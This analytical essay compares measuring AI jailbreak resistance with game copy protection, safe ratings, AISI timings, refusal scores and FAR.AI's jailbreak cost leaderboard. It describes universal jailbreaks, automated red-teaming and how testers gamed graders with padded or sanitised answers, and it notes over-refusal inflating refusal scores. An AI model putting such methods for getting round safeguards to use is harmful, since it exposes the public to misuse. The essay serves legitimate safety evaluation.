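An hour of testing is probably worth more than an average hour of public effort, though the arithmetic so far has counted them equally. Sharma and colleagues explained the system's design to their testers and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed before they tried again. Participants in the public challenge had an automatic grader. As Anthropic points out, a real attacker could check an answer only by trying to follow the instructions, which is much slower and harder.

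If an hour of testing is as effective as ten hours of public effort, 1,000 hours of testing without a break count as 10,000, and the upper limit on expected breaks in the public's 10,000 hours falls from 30 to three. Lowering that limit to 0.05 would require each hour of testing to be as effective as 600 hours of public effort.

However, total testing hours can overstate how thoroughly a safeguard was tested, because some of those hours test the grader more than the safeguard. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading, either by asking harmless-sounding versions of the questions or by producing very long answers that picked up points through volume.

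A bigger problem with the average is that the first break tends to come from the best attackers. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage design without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was good evidence about its participants but poor evidence about those experts, and a public release is open to everybody, including people whom no bounty has attracted.

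Attackers also copy each other. If 500 people pursue only 50 different ideas between them, a 1,000-hour safeguard lasts about 20 hours instead of two. But testers repeat ideas as well, so their quiet hours shrink too. If repetition discounts both groups equally, the ceiling of 30 doesn't move. (Copying after a success is another matter, since one published method can serve everybody, as a cracked program does.)

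Most public attempts probably don't target the guarded domains. If only one public hour in ten is spent on a guarded domain, the ceiling drops by a factor of ten. The domain also matters when interpreting tests of known jailbreaks. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public techniques on Fable 5 with single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model complied with none of the requests. That result conflicts with 0DIN's first-day successes only if 0DIN's jailbreaks worked on the kinds of request that the classifiers guard against.

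A tenfold discount for skill and another for subject would reduce the ceiling from 30 expected breaks to 0.3, or about a 26% chance of at least one. On those assumptions, 1,000 hours of testing without a break would be fairly reassuring. But the discounts are guesses, and automated search raises the expected number of breaks.

Human testers made about 114 attempts per hour of effort against the production version of the constitutional classifiers. A program making one attempt per second would match their total of 198,000 in 55 hours. Each automated attempt is probably less useful than a human one, because automated attempts are often small variations on each other and an account that sends thousands of them is easy to notice. But they take so little effort that an attacker can make up much of the difference by sending more of them.

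Anthropic uses the method itself. For Fable 5, an automated red-teamer had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task, and it could restart or rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. Most of the tasks were simple. By launch, Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of the production system on more complex and realistic tasks. Its stated goal was to make any remaining universal jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

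## How copy protection came to aim at delay

Publishers of computer games were trying to slow attackers down, without expecting to stop them, more than twenty years before Anthropic set a similar goal for Fable 5. Copy protection is any technical measure meant to keep people from copying software or running it without paying, and a crack removes or bypasses it. Early publishers had hoped to make games that nobody could crack. According to The Digital Antiquarian, a blog on the history of computer games, they divided when this proved close to impossible. Some kept building more elaborate schemes, which crackers also beat in the long run. Others settled for simple protection that would deter casual copying, because they expected experts to crack the game anyway and preferred to spend the money on making it better.

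### One crack serves everyone

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers explained why protection that stops nearly everybody can still fail. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways people share copied files, from peer-to-peer networks to discs passed between friends. They made three assumptions:

- A few users will always be able to get a widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
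- Users will copy things if they can and if the things interest them.
- Fast connections link the users.

If these assumptions hold, copy protection has to stop even the most skilled user, because everyone else can copy what that user extracts. If a scheme stops 99.99% of a million buyers, a hundred still get through, and any one of them can supply the rest. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a blog commentary on the paper, called this "break once, infringe anywhere" and pointed out that a copy-prevention technology would have to be perfect to work.

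Cracking tools spread through the same networks as the files. A program called DeCSS, which removed the encryption from DVDs, appeared on websites and T-shirts, although US law made it a crime to develop such tools. Biddle and colleagues called a protection system weak if what someone learns by breaking one copy can be used to break the others. Making each copy different removes that weakness but doesn't help a film studio much, since the first person to extract the film can still share it with everyone.

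The damage this does depends on how fast the copies travel. Biddle and colleagues argued that even sophisticated protection would be useless if files instantly reached everyone who wanted them, while even weak protection would work well if people shared files only within isolated groups of friends. Real networks fall between these extremes. In 2002 songs were easy to download, but films were so large that only very determined or price-sensitive users would bother when they could rent one for a few dollars. Copyright owners could also slow the network through the courts, which had ordered Napster, an early file-sharing service with a central index, to block copyrighted songs. Its users left as the selection shrank.

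Biddle and colleagues expected copying to become easier regardless, and they doubted that stronger protection would pay. A protected song costs money and does less than the free copy, so they thought a vendor would probably earn more by selling unprotected songs and competing on price and convenience. Their argument assumes that a free copy already exists, but a game publisher has no free version to compete with in the days or weeks before someone cracks a new game.

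### Two months for Spyro

The American studio Insomniac had already tried to lengthen that period. Its 1999 PlayStation game *Spyro 2* had what the studio considered good copy protection, but crackers broke it in little more than a week. For the sequel, *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*, Insomniac assumed that any protection could be cracked. Dodd, the programmer who built the sequel's protection, writes in *Keeping the Pirates at Bay* (2001) that the goal was to slow the pirates down for as long as possible.

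The game's existing copy protection checked that the disc was an original. This tied up the disc drive for about ten seconds, so the game could do it only once, at startup, and a cracker had only that one check to defeat. Dodd therefore added checksums, which are numbers calculated from blocks of the program. If somebody changes the code, the numbers change too. The checksums covered overlapping blocks and ran at many points in the game, so it was hard to alter anything without causing at least one checksum to fail.

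Dodd also wanted crackers to think that they had succeeded when they hadn't. When a check failed, a modified copy took away eggs and gems that the player needed to open later levels, or crashed in odd ways, rather than stopping right away. The European version also switched languages at random. Dodd assumed that crackers rarely play a game for long before releasing a crack. Several pirate groups released patches that seemed to work, and players wasted discs on them and argued about whether the patch or their own copying was at fault.

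A working patch took more than two months, and one for the European version took another month. According to Dodd, most games make 30% to 50% of their total sales in their first two months. *Spyro 2* made about half of its sales up to December 2000 in its first two months.

Those percentages cover all sales made while the game was protected, which far outnumber the sales that protection saved. Most early customers would presumably have bought the game even with a crack available. Dodd concedes that the effect on piracy is extremely difficult to measure, and the case that protection was worthwhile rests partly on how little work it took. One programmer spent three to four weeks on it, which together with earlier planning came to slightly less than 2% of the programming time. The protection also added an hour to the preparation of each test disc and made debugging much harder. Dodd's biggest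 worry was a false positive, which would sabotage the game for a paying customer.

Dodd's account also explains why some protection delays crackers longer than its technical difficulty would suggest. Cracking was a hobby, few people were good at it, and they had limited time. They could break a game with only standard protection in less than a day, sometimes in seconds with an existing tool, but a game with new protection was not cracked until somebody was free to work on it. In the m/N formula for the wait until the first break, Insomniac was trying to raise m, the hours a cracker needed, and to lower N, the number of people willing and able to try.

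Difficulty can also attract crackers, because the longer a famous game stays uncracked, the more prestige there is in cracking it first. Paradox, the group that finally cracked *Year of the Dragon*, thanked the "Sony coders" for such interesting protection.

### Replacing protection after a break

Dodd thought that novelty was a great advantage in itself, and that writing a new implementation was better than reusing old code, even code that had worked. Renewable protection builds this novelty into the product by letting the vendor replace keys or code after somebody breaks them. Satellite television companies changed the keys that unlock their broadcasts every few seconds, so a stolen key soon became useless. Biddle and colleagues warned that this would stop working if pirates could pass along each new key quickly enough. They also noted that a company's exposure grows with the number of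 customers who share a key, which put satellite companies at more risk than cable companies.

Blu-ray applied the same idea to films on disc. If hackers extracted a player's keys, the body that licensed the encryption could revoke them, and discs made afterwards would not open with those keys. Another system, BD+, let studios put new protection code on each new disc. Hackers extracted keys in early 2007, the licensing body revoked them that spring, and hackers had new ones within weeks. They later broke BD+ too, and new versions of its code delayed them for only a limited time.

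This kind of renewal can protect only what the publisher has yet to sell. A new key doesn't protect a disc already on someone's shelf or a film already on a file-sharing network. Renewal is even harder when the protection is built into hardware. Biddle and colleagues considered proposals to build copy detectors into sound and video cards and predicted that the detectors would be ineffective within days, while customers would expect to keep the cards for years. By contrast, a developer can patch a model on its own servers for every user at once.

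Renewal suits games better than films because each game is a new program, and its publisher can give it the latest protection. A crack of last year's protection may not help much against this year's. Denuvo, an Austrian company now owned by the security firm Irdeto, built its business on this kind of renewal.

### Denuvo

Denuvo sells software that publishers build into their PC games. The software checks that a copy has a valid licence and makes the game hard to modify, so that crackers can't easily remove the check. Denuvo's customers include Electronic Arts, Ubisoft, Capcom and Sony.

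Denuvo was open about its limits early on. In Game Informer's *Game piracy isnt dead but it is on life support* (2016), its spokesman Goebl said the important thing was "to secure the first weeks after release" and that some piracy group would always find a crack eventually. Goebl was sure that publishers quickly earned back what they paid, but he had only anecdotes to support this. The leader of one cracking group, known as Bird Sister, announced a year's break from cracking single-player games to see whether sales would grow, the trade site Game Developer reported. A few days later, the group also said it was close to beating Denuvo.

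At that time *Just Cause 3*, a game with Denuvo, had gone months without a crack. By October 2017 the protection often failed within a day, according to Schneier on Security's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, but crackers were expecting a new version that might give publishers some time again. (DRM, for digital rights management, is the industry's term for technical limits on what customers can do with what they buy.)

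Denuvo later published its own research to show how much the first days mattered. TechPowerUp reposted the company's finding that 12% of the illegal downloads of a big-budget game took place within a day of the cracked copy appearing, and its warning that cracks were most expensive in the 14 days after release. The download figure shows that pirates are impatient, but not how many of them would have paid. Denuvo also had a commercial interest in the findings because it sells copy protection.

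### What a week of protection is worth

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, has made the most careful public estimate of what publishers lose. Volckmann's *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in *Entertainment Computing*, covers 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, the largest PC games store, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

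Comparing cracked with uncracked games could mislead, since the two groups might have sold differently anyway. Volckmann used the unpredictable timing of cracks to avoid this problem. Some games stayed uncracked for days and others for months, and neither a game's price nor its ratings predicted how long, as heise online's *Games* reported. If the timing is close to random, the fourth-week sales of a game that is still uncracked are a fair estimate of what a similar game cracked in its third week would have sold without the crack.

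Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann estimated sales from the numbers of new Steam reviews and active players. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* adds that the study included only single-player games.

When crackers broke Denuvo in the release week, a game lost about 20% of the revenue it would have earned with the protection intact, according to App2Top, a site covering the games industry. A crack after six weeks cost about 5%, and one after twelve weeks cost almost nothing. The first six weeks of protection were therefore worth about 15% of a game's revenue, and the next six about 5%.

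Press reports of the study give several different averages, which measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | Average loss of total revenue when crackers break the protection very early |
| 19% | Average loss of revenue per week while a crack is available |
| 15% (median 20%) | Share of total revenue that Denuvo protects |

The bottom row is the most confusing. heise online describes it as the loss that cracked games suffer during their first twelve weeks, but HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* quotes the claim that Denuvo protects "total revenue from piracy by a mean of 15% and a median of 20%". The figures are consistent under the second reading, in which a game that stays uncracked for twelve weeks saves the full 20% and one cracked at once saves nothing. The median would be 20% if at least half of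 the games lasted about twelve weeks, and early cracks of some of the others would lower the mean to 15%.

The weekly loss of 19% helps explain why total losses shrink the later a crack appears. If a crack takes a constant share of each week's revenue, the total loss is that share multiplied by the fraction of revenue still to come. A total loss of 5% from a crack at six weeks therefore implies that about 26% of the game's revenue was still to come (0.05 / 0.19). Almost no loss at twelve weeks implies that almost no revenue was left. heise online likewise explains that PC games earn very little after that point.

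*Spyro 2*, by contrast, made about half its sales after the first two months. At the same weekly loss, a crack at two months would still have cost it about 9.5% of its total revenue, so Insomniac would have had good reason to want protection that lasted longer than twelve weeks.

### Doubts about the estimate

Reviews and player counts are a reasonable substitute for sales only if their relation to sales stays the same after a crack appears. If the remaining buyers are keener than those who switch to piracy, and write more reviews, the study would underestimate the loss. Reviews also don't show what each buyer paid, so discounts could distort revenue estimates.

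The assumption of random timing is harder to check. Price and ratings don't predict when a crack will arrive, which supports the assumption, but they may not capture how eagerly people awaited a game. Dodd feared that *Year of the Dragon* was too prominent for crackers to put off. If crackers target the most anticipated games first, and those games also sell unusually fast at launch and then drop off, some of the drop that Volckmann attributes to piracy would have happened anyway.

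The study also can't show whether a publisher gains by buying Denuvo, because every game in it had the protection. People who refuse to buy games with Denuvo are missing from the sales both before and after a crack. To find the net gain, a publisher would have to subtract those lost sales and Denuvo's fee from the 15%.

One reason those people refuse is the long-standing complaint that Denuvo makes games run worse, which leaves pirates with a better product than customers. Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvos anti piracy era coming to an end* describes community tests in which a cracked copy ran more smoothly than a bought one. The tests were informal, and a cracked copy may differ in other ways, such as which updates it includes. But the complaint matches the prediction by Biddle and colleagues that protection would make the legal product less attractive. Volckmann suggested that publishers remove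 Denuvo after twelve weeks, "with minimal losses (and potential gains from consumers who strongly dislike DRM)", in a passage that heise online quotes from the study.

### Day-zero piracy in 2026

Volckmann's data end in 2022, when Denuvo could still hold off pirates for months. In early 2026 pirates began to use a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs underneath Windows, to give Denuvo's checks convincing but false answers. This leaves Denuvo in the game but unable to stop anyone from playing it. TechSpot reported that pirates had bypassed major releases, including *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert*, within a few hours. They got past the protection on *Pragmata* before its official release, according to DSOGaming. By then several outlets had reported that pirates could crack or bypass every single-player Denuvo game except those in virtual reality. HotHardware's *DRM war escalates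 as hackers crack Denuvo* noted that publishers had valued Denuvo for delaying piracy past the launch, and that the delay had shrunk from weeks to hours.

These bypasses are less attractive than ordinary cracks because users have to switch off some of Windows' security features, and DSOGaming warned that even the latest version could expose a PC to hackers. If they were equally attractive, Volckmann's figures would imply that Denuvo was now saving publishers almost nothing. A conventional crack avoids these problems, but it still took time to make. Outlook Respawn reported that an anonymous cracker called voices38 needed just over a month to produce the first full crack of a 2026 game.

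Denuvo may therefore still be delaying the more cautious pirates. A month after release falls between the two points at which Volckmann estimated losses of 20% and 5%. If most would-be pirates refused to use the bypass, the protection would still save a good part of the revenue at risk. The actual amount depends on how many players will take a security risk for a free game.

Irdeto spokesman Daniel Butschek said at the end of March that the company was preparing updated protection for the affected games and that it would not slow them down. TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* described the likely goal as a return to at least weeks, if not months, without a crack. Observers discussed options such as detecting hypervisors and checking licences daily, which would annoy paying customers and which pirates might get around anyway. There were some signs that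 pirates could be slowed again. TechSpot reported that they needed a few days to crack *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, whose protection was apparently a little harder to beat.

In September Denuvo also sued the cracker voices38 in a US federal court for bypassing its protection on 26 games. Voices38 had released five cracks in a single day earlier that month. Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that this seemed to be Denuvo's first lawsuit against a cracker in a US court. Soon afterwards the group behind the hypervisor bypasses reportedly shut down. One of its members cited legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026).

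The lawsuit has had less effect on voices38, the cracker it targets. Denuvo obtained court orders for account details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, the owner of Steam, but could not identify voices38 from the responses, and somebody deleted one of the Steam accounts on the day the court approved the requests. Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Denuvo asked for 90 more days in late November. Sobiraj (2026) added in *Denuvo versus voices38* that voices38 was meanwhile still releasing cracks. When only a few people can crack Denuvo, scaring off one group can delay cracks significantly, but a single person who isn't scared can supply everybody.

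### When delay is worth buying

Publishers could justify paying for protection they expected to fail mainly because games earn so much of their money early. On Volckmann's estimates, if a PC game would earn $50 million with its protection intact, a crack in the release week costs the publisher $10 million and a crack after six weeks costs $2.5 million, so keeping crackers out for those six weeks is worth $7.5 million. If the same revenue came in evenly over five years, the game would earn only about $1.15 million in six weeks. A crack that took 19% of each week's revenue would then cost the publisher about $220,000 over that period.

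A publisher also needs to estimate the loss from a crack to tell whether the protection is worth its price. For years publishers bought Denuvo based on little more than anecdotes, though they could see how their own sales changed when a crack appeared. Volckmann's estimate is uncertain, but a publisher can tolerate that because its worst case is limited. A crack on the first day costs about a fifth of one game's revenue on average, and the publisher can change its protection for the next game.

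Denuvo's lawsuit lists *FIFA 20* and *PES 2020*, football games from 2019. If piracy stops mattering after twelve weeks, cracks of games this old can hardly cost their publishers anything. They may still hurt Denuvo, which owns none of the games and told the court that the cracks damage its business of selling protection.

The publisher chooses the protection and loses the revenue when it fails. It can decide for itself how much piracy to accept and when to remove Denuvo. Paying customers whose games run worse are also harmed, but they can refuse to buy the publisher's next game, which gives it a reason to consider their complaints. Because it is risking its own money, a publisher doesn't need anyone else's agreement to gamble on six weeks of protection, whereas an AI developer arguably would if the people harmed by a jailbreak were outsiders.

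## Measuring the time or money it takes to break a safeguard

A game publisher can judge copy protection by the number of days between release and the first crack, because a game's revenue falls over time after release. A developer whose safety case depends on jailbreaks being slow and costly also needs to measure how long they take or how much they cost. The measure could be calendar days, hours of work or dollars, and a result in one of these units is a poor guide to the others.

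### Days, hours and dollars

News reports usually give the calendar time between a model's release and its jailbreak. SecurityWeek, for example, placed Pliny's disputed jailbreak of Fable 5 "shortly after" the model's launch. Calendar time depends on the number of attackers as well as the strength of the safeguards.

Hours of effort count only the time attackers spend working. A measure in money covers whatever an attacker has to pay for, such as skilled labour, the developer's usage fees and new accounts to replace banned ones.

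Suppose an expert needs six hours of work to break a safeguard. The safeguard lasts six hours after release if the expert starts immediately, but a month if nobody that skilled tries until then. PlayStation games similarly stayed uncracked until a capable cracker was free. At an assumed $200 an hour, the break costs $1,200, but a hobbyist would do it for nothing, and a criminal who doesn't know any such expert may be unable to buy it at all.

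### What a safe's rating specifies

The safe industry has a good model for a time rating. UL, an American testing company (formerly Underwriters Laboratories), rates safes by how long they resist burglary. To earn the TL-15 rating, a safe must resist for 15 minutes while UL's testers attack the door and front face with hand tools, portable power tools, carbide drills and devices that apply pressure. TL-30 requires 30 minutes against the same tools plus power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. The testers are professionals who know how the safe is built. The clock runs only while they are working on the safe, and they succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole all the way through.

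A TL-15 rating helps a buyer compare safes because UL fixes the attacker's skill and tools, how time is counted, and what counts as success. It doesn't predict that a burglar will need 15 minutes. Most burglars would take longer because they lack the testers' skill and knowledge of the design. One with a cutting torch might be faster, and UL has separate ratings for safes that resist torches.

Every burglar who breaks into a TL-30 safe has to repeat the half hour of work, but a jailbreak that took hours to find may take seconds to copy. A time-to-break for an AI safeguard therefore measures only the first attacker's work. Anthropic's draft severity scale has separate scores for the difficulty of finding a technique and the difficulty of using it.

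### AISI's stopwatch

AISI has been timing how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the same fortyfold difference that Davies described, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

The two times measure somewhat different work, though. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack that worked on the earlier model, while the seven hours include developing a new one. The later model's developer had evidently blocked the known attacks, which is valuable because it stops everyone who can only copy existing ones. But the ratio of the two times doesn't show how much harder it became to invent an attack.

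AISI found gaps nearly as large between models of the same age, and between different subjects on one model. Davies gave these approximate times in the same month:

| Comparison | Quicker break | Slower break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

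Open-weight models, whose users can remove the guardrails, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the summary published with Davies's talk.

Developers need to measure how long each new model takes to break, because they can't assume that a more capable model will take longer. AISI compared models' robustness in a public attack competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the differences to how much work developers put into their defences.

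Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric". One reason is that the testers keep improving. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress, his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks. An attack that took his team seven hours in 2025 would probably have taken it many more in 2023.

Another problem is the small number of measurements. Suppose that seven hours is the result of a single attempt, and that a break is equally likely in any hour of work. The 95% confidence interval for the true average would then run from about two hours to 280. Real red-teaming times probably vary less, since experts build on what they learn, but one timed break is still weak evidence.

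### Six hours for GPT-5.5, and "within hours" for GPT-5.6

AISI's most recent precise time for breaking a safeguard is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had flagged for the test, including tasks where the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. A configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

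OpenAI reports that AISI often developed its universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, but gives no exact times. Some let the model carry out long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability on public hacking benchmarks.

AISI's testers could see the safety reasoner and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked, and they had the exact wording of OpenAI's safeguard policy. A developer could find out how much time this extra access saved them by having comparable teams attack the same safeguards with and without it.

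None of the blog posts that AISI had listed by late November 2026 had a title announcing a newer time for breaking a safeguard. Most of the public evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations attacked the model and its safeguards together, with feedback on which layer had blocked them. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model able to do the work. For cybersecurity, the teams tested that ability on a benchmark of exploit-writing tasks. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met these criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

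In its account of the private teams' work, OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the teams spent. Without that figure, outsiders can't even calculate the 3/n upper limit on how often a break might occur.

OpenAI reports that its automated searches used over 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6 and 200,000 for Astra. The Astra figure covers only one part of the work and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, which OpenAI says had also become more efficient. The difference therefore doesn't show that Astra got less than a third of the testing. An hour of computing, like an hour of expert time, can accomplish much more in one test than in another.

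### Refusal rates

Developers also publish robustness scores that don't measure the time or money needed to break a safeguard. Two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to the system card, OpenAI had told attacking models to write prompts that would get past GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. The effect is even stronger in biology, where Astra refused 98.2% of the jailbreak prompts in the most severe category and GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3%. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts in OpenAI's ordinary tests. Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which is some evidence that Astra had learned more than how to resist one attacker.

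The scores also leave out the production safeguards, so they measure only refusal training. Even there, Astra's 91.5% doesn't translate directly into attacker effort. If each prompt in the cyber set were an independent try, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to get one forbidden answer from Astra (1/0.085) and between two and three from GPT-5.6 Sol (1/0.41). That would be about a fivefold improvement, but 12 tries would still be very little work for a program, and one forbidden answer is not a universal jailbreak.

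A model can also raise its refusal score by refusing more of everything. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, scored 87.5% on the cyber set, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, avoided this problem by also reporting how often models allowed benign requests. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%.

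Another OpenAI test comes closer to a time rating. An attacking program converses with the model, adapts to its answers and makes a set number of attempts. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Plotting the pass rate against the number of attempts shows how quickly the rate falls as the attacker keeps trying. This test also excludes the production safeguards.

### FAR.AI's price list

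In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit AI research group in Berkeley, California, put prices on jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) started from 67 techniques, largely adapted from public papers, code and forums, with more than 100 million permitted combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from the same techniques.

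They tried these candidates on leading models through the paid developer interface. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every candidate on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so they tested in rounds. A candidate that worked on at least four of eight requests in a domain went on to another 24. If it worked on at least half of those, they ran it on the domain's full set of 72. They called a candidate universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain.

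| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also held against every candidate.

The $58 and $278 averages are the amount spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They imply that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for Grok's cyber domain alone. It also warns that the figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what it would sell for.

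### The formula behind the prices

An attacker needs one working jailbreak, not 63. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected cost of finding the first one. Their attacker takes candidates in random order and screens each on eight requests. A candidate that works on at least half of them goes through a longer test of 103 requests in total, and the attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

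cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R

- c is the average price of one attempt, based on the developer's usage fees.
- The square bracket is the average number of attempts per candidate, where s is the share of candidates that pass the screen.
- V is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so V / W is roughly how many the attacker has to go through.
- R is a correction for near-duplicates.

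The long test has 103 requests because that is the smallest number needed to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of accepting the weaker one and a 20% chance of missing the stronger one. In calculating W, Timm and colleagues also mark down inconsistent candidates. A candidate that worked on half the requests or fewer gets no credit, and only those that worked on at least 90% count as fully reliable.

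Suppose an attempt costs 25 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, and 63 in 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate and tries about 16 candidates. That comes to 278 attempts and about $70 before the correction for duplicates. An attacker who skipped the screen and ran all 103 requests on every candidate would pay about $410.

With FAR.AI's real data, the formula gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Both ranges leave out biology, where neither model yielded a universal jailbreak. Without the screen, the ranges rise to $719–$954 for Grok and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini.

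Breaking Grok's cyber safeguards costs $24, $206 or $954, depending on the definition. The definition also changes which domain looks weakest. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to break by the simple average, but by the formula it is the most expensive of the four in which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks. The order of the models is more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the formula's settings widely, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and the other two models cost far more.

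### Near-duplicates

The correction R is meant for cases in which many successful jailbreaks are variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues measure how similar two candidates are by dividing the number of techniques they share by the total number of different techniques the two use, ignoring any technique that all candidates have in common. They use these similarities to calculate the effective number of distinct successes. R is the apparent number of successes divided by this effective number.

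If no two of ten equally good jailbreaks share a technique, they count as ten effective successes and R is 1. If all ten are identical, they count as one effective success and R is 10. If every pair has an overlap of one half, the effective number is 10² / (10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8, and R is 5.5. The estimated time or money needed to break the safeguard is then 5.5 times as high as it would be for ten unrelated jailbreaks.

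Timm and colleagues justify this correction by saying that one slightly bigger needle in a haystack is harder to find than many scattered ones. That seems wrong for the attacker they describe, who draws candidates at random. If ten of 1,000 candidates are working jailbreaks, the first draw has a 1% chance of finding one, whether or not the ten resemble each other. Without the correction, their estimates would be lower.

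The correction makes more sense as a measure of how easily the developer can recover, because a single fix might block ten near-duplicate jailbreaks, while ten unrelated ones might need ten fixes.

### What the grader misses

An automated grader built on a small OpenAI model classified each attempt as a success or a failure. To count as a success, an answer had to comply with the request, stay on the subject and contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. To check the grader's accuracy, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand and rechecked every disagreement. The grader agreed with the final labels on 89% of answers. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

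Missing a quarter of the successes makes a 75% threshold much harder to reach. If the errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak with a true success rate p would have a measured rate of 0.764p + 0.023(1 − p), so it would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%.

In biology, the grader missed a third of the real successes and counted no failures as successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the threshold for a universal jailbreak. Grok and Gemini, the two models that broke easily in every other domain, yielded no universal jailbreaks in biology. Their biology safeguards may be stronger, but the grader's errors could also be part of the reason.

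The problem can't be as bad as this calculation suggests for every jailbreak, because the expert candidates did produce ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. The error rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 60 successful biology answers. FAR.AI chose most of the 600 answers to balance the grader's verdicts, so the rate may differ for a jailbreak that nearly always works. Still, a "none found" result is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the grader missed only 11% of successes.

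The grader also doesn't check whether an answer is correct. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research suggesting that jailbreaks reduce the quality of answers less as models become more capable. In cybersecurity, a developer can test usefulness directly on hacking tasks, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. Chemistry and biology have no test that is as quick and safe, so measurements there depend on graders and checklists.

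### How much skill changes the price

The expert's candidates came from the same list of techniques as the random ones, so comparing the two sets shows how much it helps to know which techniques to combine. On Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, against 6.3% of the random ones, which is about 12 times the success rate. On Gemini, the shares were 46.2% and 1.8%, or about 26 times the success rate.

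If every candidate cost the same to test, the average price would fall from $58 to less than $5 for Grok and from $278 to about $11 for Gemini. The real saving would be smaller, because most of the expert's candidates go on to the longer and more expensive rounds. These prices also leave out the expert's pay, which for a single hour might well exceed the usage fees for finding a jailbreak.

Even this comparison probably understates what skill can do. The red-teamer had to spread the 500 candidates evenly over 23 basic strategies and did not tailor them to any one model. Timm and colleagues observe that the red-teamer's attacks did best where random search had already done well, and they conclude that expertise improved attacks on known weak points and did not uncover new ones. But the red-teamer was not allowed to introduce new techniques, and so had little chance to find new weak points.

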